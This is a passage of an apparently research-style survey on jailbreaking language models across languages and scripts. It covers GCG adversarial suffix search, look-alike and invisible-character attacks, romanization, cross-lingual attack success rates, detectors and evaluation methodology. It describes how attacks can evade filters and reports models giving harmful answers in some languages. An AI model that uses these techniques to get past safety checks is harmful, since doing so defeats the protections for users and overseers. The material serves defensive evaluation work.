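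NFKC causes different damage, such as turning "10²" into "102", which changes the answer to a mathematics question. In Chinese, it replaces the usual full-width commas and question marks with ASCII ones, so a filter that flagged every text altered by NFKC would flag most Chinese messages. It also splits a common Thai vowel into two code points, which can give a model unfamiliar tokens for ordinary words. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

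A test on ASCII English text would detect none of this, because normalization and the deletion of invisible characters leave ASCII letters unchanged. Tests of attacks can also overlook effects that depend on the script. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for detecting machine-written text, inserts zero-width characters, including joiners and non-joiners, and describes its changes as language-agnostic and invisible to readers of any language. But in Persian, a non-joiner between two connected letters visibly separates them and may create another word. The benchmark's example of a look-alike substitution, a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one, cannot be applied to a sentence written only in Devanagari.

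### Deleting, replacing, flagging and script-aware rules

The table compares four ways to clean text. The last applies NFKC to letters but not to superscripts, keeps joiners where the script needs them, and replaces look-alikes only in words that also contain Latin letters.

| Text | NFKC | Delete invisible characters | Replace look-alikes everywhere | Script-aware rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word with a Cyrillic "а" | No change | No change | Repaired | Repaired |
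| English word in bold letters | Repaired | No change | Mostly repaired | Repaired |
| English word with zero-width joiners | No change | Repaired | No change | Repaired |
| Persian "a letter" | No change | Becomes "names" | Becomes partly Latin | No change |
| Russian "Москва" ("Moscow") | No change | No change | Becomes partly Latin | No change |
| 10² | Becomes 102 | No change | No change | No change |

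Replacing look-alikes everywhere damages multilingual text more than any other option. For example, the confusables data groups the Arabic letter alef with the Latin "l". But on paultendo's altered English documents, this replacement restored every changed term and brought the token count back to normal, so it suits a service that accepts only English.

The Unicode Consortium gives exact conditions for keeping joiners and non-joiners. A non-joiner may stay between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian request. Either character may stay after the mark that joins consonants in Indic scripts. A joiner inside an English word meets neither condition, so a program can delete it safely. The conditions are for names and other identifiers, so a chatbot would also need an exception for emoji. The conditions can still be abused, because Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, and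 most of the other sequences they allow look the same with or without it.

Even script-aware replacement misses an English word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, unless the program detects that the rest of the paragraph is in English. It can also damage the Russian word "SMS-ка" ("text message"), which mixes Latin and Cyrillic, if the program doesn't split words at hyphens.

Flagging leaves the text intact, but a suitable rule is hard to find. Japanese routinely combines three scripts, and the Unicode Consortium's check allows for this. One of its stricter settings allows Latin alongside most other major scripts but not alongside Cyrillic or Greek, because they share many letter shapes with Latin. A service that applied this setting to whole messages would flag a Russian message containing the word "iPhone" but not a Hindi one.

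paultendo suggests flagging documents that use too many tokens for their length in bytes. This would put some languages at a disadvantage. If words have five letters in both languages, GPT-4o's tokenizer spends about 0.24 tokens per byte on English and 0.60 on Amharic. An ordinary Amharic letter could therefore look like an English one full of odd characters.

A service could also give the model the original text and have the filter check both the original and a cleaned copy. The Persian request would then reach the model with its spelling intact, and bold letters and hidden characters would still not hide harmful text from the filter. But if the filter blocks a prompt whenever either version looks harmful, its false positive rate can only rise. Measuring that increase would require testing harmless prompts in Persian, Russian and every other language the service accepts.

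## Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak prompts tested across languages

Adversarial suffixes are usually ASCII whatever the language of the request, partly because widely available software searches only for ASCII strings by default.

### How the search works, and where script comes in

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, the search method behind most of the suffixes discussed so far. GCG scores each suffix by how likely it makes the model to start its answer by agreeing, with words like "Sure, here's how", because a model that has started to agree often goes on to answer the request.

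With a 20-token suffix and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. That is too many to test, so GCG uses the model's gradients to pick promising ones.

GCG's search scores a particular sequence of tokens, but a tokenizer may split the same text differently, as Llama 3's does with "peng" and "uin". Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open-source version of GCG, therefore discards any string that does not produce the same tokens when tokenized again. By default, it also excludes tokens that contain non-ASCII characters.

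Even without the ASCII restriction, the search would work better in some scripts than in others. The check would reject most combinations of tokens that hold only part of a character, because they don't form valid text. But if a tokenizer has learned almost no merges for a script, as with Armenian in Qwen's tokenizer, a valid string can be split in only one or a few ways and nearly always passes. These predictions are based on how the tokenizers work and still need testing.

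The score used in a suffix search also depends on language. In English, "Sure" is a single token that few refusals start with. In Hindi, an older tokenizer may produce a first token that contains only two of the first letter's three bytes, and 64 Devanagari code points, including all the basic consonants, start with the same two bytes. An agreement and a refusal can then start with the same token, so scoring only the first token would give the search little information.

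A suffix is also specific to one vocabulary, because another model's tokenizer may split the same characters into different tokens. Some suffixes work on other models anyway, but their strength varies a lot even on the model they were made for. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma 2 model, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. The results of an experiment that tests one suffix in ten languages may therefore depend as much on the suffix as on the languages.

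Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect to the markers that chat software inserts just before the model's answer. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these markers, the attacks consistently failed. In successful attacks, the suffix dominated the information reaching the markers, and the request contributed very little. If a suffix can dominate in this way whatever the language of the request, one that works in English might also work well in Hindi. This is only a guess, because the requests came from English test sets.

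Non-exhaustive searches found one suffix made natively in another script. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, restricted GCG to Chinese characters and attacked Llama 2. The resulting string is gibberish to Chinese speakers, but it made the model return a particular web address. This shows that GCG can succeed with Chinese characters, but a single example with a harmless target doesn't give an attack success rate. Measuring $k$ in SmoothLLM's guarantee for Chinese would require a larger collection of such strings.

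A 2023 prompt-hacking competition provides clearer evidence of a script effect. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that a defense separating the letters of the user's text failed against Chinese, whose single characters still carry meaning.

### One attack prompt in ten languages

Atil and colleagues gave six models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench in ten languages. One of their attacks was a long prompt that combines rules against refusing with an adversarial suffix, which its designers had optimized to make GPT-4o start its answer with "Sure". The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer under this attack, for five of the models.

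| Language | Script | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 15% | 0% | 94.5% | 47.5% | 99.5% |
| Spanish | Latin | 7.5% | 14.5% | 94% | 23.5% | 98.5% |
| German | Latin | 30.5% | 30.5% | 98% | 23.5% | 99% |
| Turkish | Latin | 5% | 44% | 90.5% | 92% | 94.5% |
| Swahili | Latin | 37.5% | 47.5% | 81% | 85.5% | 83% |
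| Chinese | Han | 32.5% | 45% | 85% | 77% | 92% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 17% | 8% | 92% | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| Korean | Hangul | 18.5% | 16.5% | 87% | 87% | 89.5% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 82% | 13% | 72.5% | 87.5% | 88% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 38.5% | 16% | 60% | 81.5% | 71% |

Without an attack, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to at most 8% of requests in any language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to at most 6%. In English, the attack lowered Claude's rate from 6% to zero, and Atil and colleagues report that Claude usually resisted the prompt's tricks and refused. In their example, Claude refused a request in English but answered the Turkish version as "fictional" research.

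The AdvBench results are similar. Claude's rate was 0.2% in English, 52% in Chinese and 51% in Turkish, while GPT-4o's was 92.5% in Bengali and 3% in Turkish. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from a few unusual requests in HarmBench, but they could be specific to this prompt.

GPT-4o also judged whether the answers were harmful. To check its labels, native speakers annotated 100 answers in each language except Swahili. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English. Claude's highest rate, 47.5%, is for Swahili, where GPT-4o's labels did not get this check.

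These results are weak evidence about the suffix itself, because Atil and colleagues did not test the prompt's rules and its suffix separately. The rules may account for most of the prompt's success. In English, the prompt succeeded far more often on Qwen and the smaller Llama than on GPT-4o, the model it was optimized for. Atil and colleagues also don't say whether they translated the rules. If they left them in English, every test in another language used a mixed-language prompt.

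### Why script doesn't explain the pattern

Script doesn't decide the outcome, since the five languages in Latin letters don't behave alike. GPT-4o has its lowest rate in Turkish, where Llama 3.1 70B has its highest. The averages show no consistent pattern either.

| Model | Average, five Latin-script languages | Average, five others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 20% |
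| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95% | 88% |

Bengali accounts for much of GPT-4o's gap, since the average for the other four non-Latin languages is 27%.

The tokenizer alone can't explain the pattern. Both Llama models use the same tokenizer, so they received identical tokens for the same prompt. But the attack succeeded more often on the smaller model in Spanish (94% against 23.5%) and on the larger model in Telugu (81.5% against 60%).

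Safety training fits the larger Llama's results better. Its rate was below 50% only in English, Spanish and German, the only three of the ten languages that Meta officially supports for Llama 3.1. The rate was 77% in Chinese, which is well-resourced but not officially supported. This pattern is suggestive, but Meta's list doesn't show how many refusals the training data contained in each language.

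Limited comprehension may lower the rates for the smaller models. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model must be proficient in a language to follow an attack's instructions. Another of their attacks turned each request into a logical formula and translated the names in it. With Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili, this attack succeeded on 12% of HarmBench requests, compared with 17% for the plain requests. The model scored 35% on a Swahili knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. The study also doesn't count "invalid" answers as unsafe, so a confused answer lowers the unsafe rate just as a refusal does.

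Replacing the names in the logical formulas with synonyms also changed the success rate, by as much as 33 percentage points, and by 31 points on one model in English. Many of the gaps between languages in the main table are smaller than that.

Translation quality can have an equally large effect. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, attacks on Qwen3-4B in Russian succeeded 43% of the time when an open translation model had translated the English prompts, and 12% of the time when Google Translate had. In Arabic, the rates were 28% and 7%. The script, language and tokenizer were the same in each pair. Testing with only the open translation model would have made Russian seem far more dangerous than English, where the rate was 3%.

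Even comparisons between the same two languages can give different results. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested manually written jailbreak prompts on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, collecting 38,400 answers. Bilingual researchers translated the 32 underlying requests and checked the translations. The prompts succeeded consistently more often in Chinese than in English, even though two of the four models come from Chinese companies. Atil and colleagues' attack prompt also succeeded more often in Chinese on GPT-4o and Claude, but its success rates on both open Qwen models were slightly lower in Chinese.

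### Defenses that check the answer

Atil and colleagues also tested a defense in which the model writes an answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and revises it if necessary. Against the attack prompt on HarmBench, the defense worked well on the two commercial models, but not equally well in every language. GPT-4o's rate fell from 15% to 0.5% in English and from 82% to 25% in Bengali.

On Llama 3.1 70B, the defense lowered the rate in Chinese from 77% to 45.5% but raised it in English from 47.5% to 84.5%. Testing the defense in only one of these languages would have missed its opposite effect in the other. In Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the defense changed the rate by less than 5% of its original value.

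The other defense was a small classifier that reads the model's answer and, in some versions, the question. A suffix can't directly affect a version that reads only the answer. The team trained the classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests in all ten languages. The best versions reached F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.89 on answers to the two attacks, but only 0.68 on other models' answers to plain requests, where nearly half of the answers they flagged were acceptable. One likely reason is that harmful answers are rarer without an attack, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged answers. The team did not test either defense on harmless requests, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

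### Attacks in South Asian languages, and what counts as success

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, tested 12 models on about 45,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. They report that jailbreaks succeeded on average 75.5% of the time in a language's native script, 41.6% in romanized text and 48.8% in prompts that mixed the two line by line.

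The tasks in this part of the benchmark are harmless Wikipedia texts wrapped in typical jailbreak language, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The model has to reply in a structured format with "refuse", "comply" or "abstain" and a reason. Choosing "comply" counts as a successful jailbreak even though the task is safe, so these rates don't measure how often models give harmful answers.

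When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri dropped the format and let models answer freely, the measured attack success rate rose to nearly 100%, because any answer without a refusal counted as a success, even a helpful summary of an encyclopedia article. Few of the benchmark's requests are harmful. The free-answer version has only five harmful requests per language, and models failed to refuse 12% to 21% of them.

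The finding that English attacks transfer to South Asian languages has the same limitation. When English attack wording surrounded South Asian text, average success ranged from 59% in Nepali to 69% in Urdu. Demands for a particular output format succeeded 68% to 77% of the time, compared with 46% to 61% for orders to ignore instructions. This shows that models follow English formatting instructions when the rest of the prompt is in another language. That is ordinary behavior on a harmless task, so it doesn't show that the same wording would unlock harmful answers.

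### Why romanized text could lower the rate

The drop for romanized text is large in every language, from 23 percentage points in Tamil to 43 in Urdu, but it varies much more between models. The rate fell by 64 points for Gemma 2 9B and 9 for GPT-4o, and barely changed for Qwen 1.5 7B and Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the effect to tokenization. They correlated several properties of the text with the change in success between native script and the other versions.

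| Property of the text | Correlation, romanized | Correlation, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Latin letters | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Bytes per character | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| Tokens per character | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The correlations of about 0.3 are with the share of Latin letters and with bytes per character. Neither measure depends on a tokenizer, and both change automatically when someone rewrites Hindi in Latin letters. Tokens per character, the only measure here that does depend on the tokenizer, explains about 1% of the variation. The signs are also hard to reconcile with a simple explanation. The change in success is usually negative, so a positive correlation means that texts with more Latin letters tended to have smaller drops.

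Lost comprehension is a plausible alternative explanation. A model that can't make sense of romanized Odia may refuse or abstain, and both count as resisting the attack. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri reviewed refusals of harmless tasks and found some in which the model wrongly claimed that the prompt contained no usable text. A model that can't interpret the input may also fail to produce the required format. Malformed answers count as abstentions in the paper, so they would also lower the success rate.

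Better recognition of harmful words could also lower it. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe a request about making a bomb that several models answered in Odia script but often refused in romanized form. The romanized version contains the word "bomb" spelled as in English, the language with the most safety training. Recognizing such words could matter for harmful requests, but it can't explain much of the drop on harmless Wikipedia texts.

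The published figures don't show how many romanized prompts led to refusals, abstentions and malformed answers, so they can't be used to separate these explanations. Some of the overall rates also conflict. Llama 3.1 405B has a success rate of 92% and an abstention rate of 40%, which add up to more than the paper's definitions allow. Llama 3.3 70B's success rate is 98% in one table and 45% in another. To measure how much comprehension the models lose, researchers could run the same harmless tasks in both scripts, without attack wording, and grade the answers for accuracy.

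The result doesn't contradict Aswal and Jaiswal's finding that respelled Hindi-English requests got past refusals more often, because their study used harmful requests written only in Latin letters. Neither study compares harmful answers to the same requests written in Devanagari and in romanized Hindi.

### Detecting meaning instead of odd characters

Unlike perplexity filters, some newer detectors are meant to recognize the request in a prompt, whatever its language. One of them uses a semantic codebook, a list of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. A multilingual model turns each listed prompt and every incoming prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. The filter blocks an incoming prompt if its vector is close enough to that of any listed prompt.

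The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that the filter caught on four test sets when its threshold allowed a false positive rate of about 1%. Google Translate produced the Russian, Chinese and Arabic versions.

| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
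| JailbreakBench | 23% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The filter's performance depended much more on the test set than on the language. In all four languages, it worked well on the second set, where attacks follow familiar templates, and missed almost everything on Aegis, which covers a wide range of unsafe requests. Translating a prompt seems to do little to get it past this filter, but phrasing it unlike the prompts in the codebook often works.

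The threshold still depends on the language. On the first set, keeping false positives near 1% required a similarity threshold of 0.79 in English, 0.75 in Russian and Chinese, and 0.74 in Arabic. The paper also proposes a single threshold of 0.66 for every language, which would block far too many harmless prompts in that set. Even thresholds above 0.66 blocked 28% of them in English, 26% in Russian, and 36% in Chinese and Arabic.

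This affects the paper's best result, a 96% average reduction in successful jailbreaks on the first set. In one of the Russian tests, which used 500 unsafe prompts, the filter stopped 209 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. At the 1% false positive setting, it would have caught only about 110 of the 500. The reduction must therefore come from a looser threshold, which blocks many more harmless prompts.

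*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* trains a detector, MLJailDe, on jailbreak and harmless prompts in English and ten other languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili. Training moves the vectors of jailbreak prompts closer together, whatever their language, and farther from those of harmless prompts. The detector's F1 score was 98.5% in the main test and averaged 97.3% over five training runs.

The multilingual examples matter far more than the special training method. When trained only on English, the same detector caught 10.6% of jailbreaks across the 11 languages. Adding unchecked translations of the training prompts raised the detection rate to 98.5%.

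MLJailDe also worked on most languages it had not seen in training. In tests that left one language out of training at a time, it caught at least 93% of jailbreaks in nine of the ten languages and 83% in Burmese. Each language had only 30 jailbreak and 30 harmless test prompts. In Burmese, the detector missed five jailbreaks and blocked two harmless prompts. The paper suggests this is because Burmese differs too much from the other languages. Poor tokenizer coverage could have the same effect, because a detector based on meaning still has to get that meaning from tokens.

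The team also asked general-purpose models to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. GPT-5 caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them. The reported precision implies that GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless prompts and Claude about 17%, compared with 0.3% for MLJailDe in its best run. MLJailDe had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection as the test, so its false positive rate could be higher on messages people actually send.

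## What a cross-script evaluation needs to measure

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with 343 harmful requests written for African settings. Judged only by how often it gave harmful answers, the model was almost as safe in Amharic (12%) as in English (9%), but it refused 83% of the English requests and only 57% of the Amharic ones. The other 31% of its Amharic answers were neither harmful nor refusals, typically because the model had missed what the request was about. *TukaBench* labels these answers "deflected". Some benchmarks count every answer except a refusal as a successful attack, which would have made the success rates 17% in English and 43% in Amharic.

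Labeling is one of several steps where a comparison between scripts can go wrong. The table lists the main errors and what an evaluator can do about each.

| Error | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Blaming the script for an effect of the tokenizer or training data | Test one language in two scripts, and vary the tokenizer and training separately |
| Using a stronger attack in one script than in another | Count edits in grapheme clusters, and match them by how well people can still read the text |
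| Testing only attacks built for English or for an undefended model | Search for suffixes in each script and against the defense |
| Overlooking harm to ordinary users | Set thresholds per language at one false positive rate, and test the ways people really write |
| Counting confusion as safety | Label confused answers separately, and measure comprehension on harmless tasks |
| Relying on a judge that works only in English | Check the judge against native speakers in every language |
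| Mistaking chance for a script effect | Test enough requests, and test the interaction between script and defense directly |

### One language in two scripts

Amharic was the only TukaBench language in a non-Latin script. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the script explains the many deflected answers in Amharic, but Amharic also differs from the other languages in grammar, vocabulary and training data. Comparing a language with itself in two scripts removes the differences in grammar and vocabulary, but not the difference in training data.

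Serbian is the cleanest case for isolating the effect of script, because Serbs use Cyrillic and Latin letters every day and software can convert one into the other almost perfectly. For example, љубав ("love") becomes "ljubav". *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) gave Gemma models 30 sentences in both scripts and compared the internal features each version activated. The overlap averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences and about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script. The models seem to represent much the same meaning in both scripts, so if a model refused a request in Latin letters but answered it in Cyrillic, poor comprehension would be an unlikely reason.

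Both Serbian alphabets put spaces between words and have no vowel signs, so a Serbian test can't reveal problems specific to Hindi or Thai. Karne's sentences also had similar token counts in both scripts, so Bambara, a West African language, is better for studying fragmentation. In Somide's figures for GPT-5's tokenizer, Bambara in Latin letters takes 1.98 times as many tokens as English, and Bambara in the N'Ko script takes 8.92 times as many. But models have probably seen very little N'Ko, so differences in results between the two scripts could also come from training data.

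For most other languages, the second script is an informal Latin spelling. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) asked six models to classify the same 2,049 Bangla prompts in both scripts. On average, the models labeled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how often four commercial models let harmful requests through to a tool. The rate rose from 43% to 70% for Hindi and from 44% to 74% for Chinese when the requests were romanized.

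Neither set of romanized prompts was typed by people. A translation model produced the Bangla prompts, which no one checked, and the Hindi prompts follow ITRANS, a technical scheme that few people use in messages. Unfamiliar spelling may explain part of the effect, so native speakers should write the romanized version or at least correct it.

The evaluator also needs to know how well the model understands each version. In *Script Gap* (2025), five models scored 5.4 points lower on average when identical health messages were written in Latin letters instead of Indian scripts. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that models can translate romanized text well while processing it with largely different internal units from those they use for native script. Safety training in one script might therefore not carry over to the other, even if the model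 understands both. For example, when Kabir and colleagues trained their small classifier only on Bangla script, its F1 score was 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on romanized text.

A useful control is a conversion that should change very little. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) romanized harmful requests in many languages, including Yoruba, which already uses Latin letters. On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate in Yoruba was 75% for the ordinary translation and zero for the "romanized" one. Losing tone marks might lower the rate somewhat, but a fall to zero suggests the conversion changed more than the spelling.

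### Varying the tokenizer and the training data

To separate the effects of script and tokenizer, an evaluator must test models that differ only in their tokenizers, each in both scripts. TokSuite's models would work, but they weren't trained to refuse harmful requests, so each would first need the same safety training. If the gap between scripts is equally large with each tokenizer, the differences between the tokenizers aren't causing it.

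*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained the same way are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so one model per tokenizer isn't enough. Three training runs per tokenizer would give at least a rough idea of how much attack results vary by chance.

To test the effect of training data separately, the evaluator could keep the tokenizer fixed and train two more versions of the model, one with extra ordinary text in the weaker script and one with extra refusals in that script. If only the refusals lower the attack success rate, the weakness more likely comes from missing safety training than from a shortage of ordinary text.

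An evaluator with only one model can still test the effect of fragmentation by splitting the Latin version of a request into as many tokens as the Cyrillic version needs, although the model will have been trained on such splits less often than on its usual ones.

The requests also have to be equally harmful in every version, which a correct translation doesn't guarantee. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two models on over 6,000 prompts that government AI institutes had translated from English. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Cantonese annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so helping with that request was no longer a violation.

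### Attacks of equal strength

Because edit distance depends on the unit, evaluators should set an attack's budget in grapheme clusters for every script. The software library from Nisfer and colleagues measures edit distance this way. Their sample texts have 0.59 clusters per code point in Telugu, 0.62 in Hindi, 0.99 in Arabic and 1.00 in Dutch.

Counting clusters makes the unit consistent, but one Chinese character still carries more meaning than one English letter. It is better to match alteration rates across scripts by readability. Native readers would see requests altered at several rates and write down what they think each one means. The evaluator would then choose, for each script, the highest rate at which readers still recover 90% of the requests. That might be 10% of clusters in English and 4% in Chinese. Readers should see the text rather than hear it, since some misspellings can't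 be heard in a recording.

The same test gives an upper limit for defenses that scramble characters. An evaluation should run these defenses with both an ASCII alphabet and one matched to the script, because nobody knows which stops more attacks.

Adversarial suffixes need two separate tests. One uses transferred suffixes, as when an attacker pastes a published English string after a Hindi request. The other uses native suffixes, which an attacker finds by running the search in Hindi. Each test needs many suffixes because they vary widely in strength.

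Attackers may also know about the defense. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B protected by a perplexity filter. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when the search took the filter into account and 8.0% when it targeted only the model. It succeeded 9.3% of the time when the tokens used in the search didn't have to match those the model would receive.

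If the attacker's search finds few strings with stable tokens in one script, the defense will look stronger there even though the attack was weaker. Evaluators should therefore report how often the same search succeeds without the defense. If it works on 80% of English requests and 20% of Hindi ones, the success rates with the defense in place aren't comparable.

Randomized defenses are harder to test because the randomness also disrupts the search for a successful attack. SmoothLLM withstood 62% to 68% of the attacks by Chen and colleagues, who consider these figures far too optimistic. A formal guarantee can help if the evaluator measures, in each script, how many characters can change before an adversarial suffix stops working.

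### Harmless prompts and thresholds

A defense can fail ordinary users in ways that a set of well-spelled questions won't reveal. The harmless prompts for each language should include:

- romanized text and messages that mix two languages
- words that need joiners or non-joiners, as in Persian and Sinhala
- program code, web addresses and mathematics
- very short messages
- requests that resemble harmful ones

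Testing perplexity filters on romanized text is especially important. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites a benchmark in which romanized Sinhala had far higher perplexity per token than Sinhala in its own script.

For the last item, TukaBench uses paired requests, such as how to cheat in online exams and how to get an edge in them. BanglaShield tests this less well. The six models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of its 698 harmless prompts, but 576 of those prompts are customer complaints that the team generated from templates.

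Thresholds should give the same false positive rate in every language, say 1%, and the evaluator has to set them on different prompts from those used in the test. This takes many prompts. If the threshold is the third-highest score among 300 harmless prompts, about 1% of them reach it, but the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. With 3,000 prompts and the thirtieth-highest score, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.4%.

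Separate thresholds also require software that detects the prompt's language, and this software may mistake romanized Hindi for English. The test should include language detection, since an attacker could exploit it to get a more lenient threshold.

Some defenses don't block any inputs, but they make the model's answers worse. To measure this, the evaluator should give the model harmless tasks with and without the defense and report the drop in accuracy alongside the attack success rate.

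### Confused answers

Command A+ complied with fewer harmful requests when the Bangla prompts were romanized, but Kabir and colleagues conclude that it failed to understand the romanized text. Its compliance fell from 32.0% in Bangla script to 17.8% in Latin letters. BanglaShield also contains offensive prompts that deserve a useful answer, and the share that Command A+ answered usefully fell from 71% to 25%. GPT-4.1 mini handled the offensive prompts equally well in both scripts, and romanization raised its compliance with harmful requests from 44% to 53%.

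When a model avoids harmful answers because it misunderstands requests, that protection can disappear as the model improves. On TukaBench's Amharic requests, deflected answers fell from 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%.

Each answer therefore needs one of three labels: harmful, refused or confused. An automatic check for gibberish can't replace the "confused" label. Ifebi and colleagues discarded answers that were in the wrong language or shorter than 20 characters, then counted every remaining answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. A fluent answer to a different question would pass this filter, so some of their very high success rates, such as 100% for Llama in Yoruba, may include confused answers.

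Evaluators can also test the model on harmless versions of the same requests. If it answers 90% of them sensibly in Cyrillic and 60% in N'Ko, many of its answers to the harmful versions in N'Ko will probably be confused too.

### Judges that work in each language

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent a model the same harmful requests several times without altering them. Checking the answers only for refusal phrases gave a measured success rate of 100%, while having another model grade them gave 50%.

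A judge's reliability also varies by language, and it isn't always higher in better-resourced languages. In the government exercise, the judge and human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. In TukaBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with native speakers on 80% of answers in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. The best of the three judges tested reached only 63% in Amharic.

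Such differences can produce a script effect where none exists. Suppose that 10% of answers are harmful in both English and Amharic. In English, the judge catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 2% of the others as harmful, so it measures 11.3%. In Amharic, it catches 80% and wrongly marks 15%, so it measures 21.5%. If $s$ is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and $f$ the share of other answers it wrongly marks, the evaluator can correct the measured rate:

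$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{s-f}.$$

To estimate $s$ and $f$, native speakers have to label a sample of answers in each language. A random sample may contain very few harmful answers. *SpeechJBB* (2026) avoided this by drawing equal numbers of answers that its judge had labeled as refusals, deflections and jailbreaks. An evaluator who does the same must reweight the sample to the original proportions before calculating $s$ and $f$. In *SpeechJBB*, 21 of the 24 disagreements between the two annotators were about whether an answer was deflected or harmful, so the labeling guidelines should use examples to distinguish the two.

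The percentage of labels on which a judge and people agree can be misleading when one label dominates. If 95% of answers are refusals, a judge that calls everything a refusal agrees with people 95% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small team could realistically follow the example of *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages. Bilingual speakers checked 5% of the judge's labels, spread over languages and types of harm, and agreed with it at a kappa of about 0.64.

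An LLM judge that ranks models correctly may still be too unreliable for comparing languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study where a judge ranked models much as people did but agreed with people significantly less in Bengali and Odia than in other languages.

Translating answers into English before judging them doesn't necessarily help. Ifebi and colleagues did this, but in preliminary tests by Atil and colleagues, the judge was more accurate on the original answers.

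### How many requests

To distinguish an attack success rate $p_1$ from another rate $p_2$, each condition needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests. The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference four times out of five, and to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. For rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 196, so about 200 requests per condition. For 10% and 15%, it gives about 680.

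Using the same requests in both scripts can reduce the number needed. If half of the requests that succeed in English also succeed in Hindi, about 150 are enough to distinguish a 10% success rate in English from a 20% rate in Hindi. Repeating requests helps less. Forty requests with five suffixes each produce 200 answers, but if answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much information as about 90 independent answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both cases.

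These numbers apply to a comparison of two rates. Testing whether a defense works less well in one script means comparing two reductions, which is a test for an interaction. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time in both scripts without the defense, and with it 10% of the time in English and 20% in Hindi. The evaluator now has to estimate four rates instead of two, and needs about 590 requests in each condition.

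It is common but unreliable to test each script separately and report that the defense had a significant effect in English but not in Hindi. *p value variability and subgroup testing* explains that if a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect and its subjects are split into two halves, each half has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. Even when the effect is identical in both halves, there is a 50% chance that exactly one will give a significant result.

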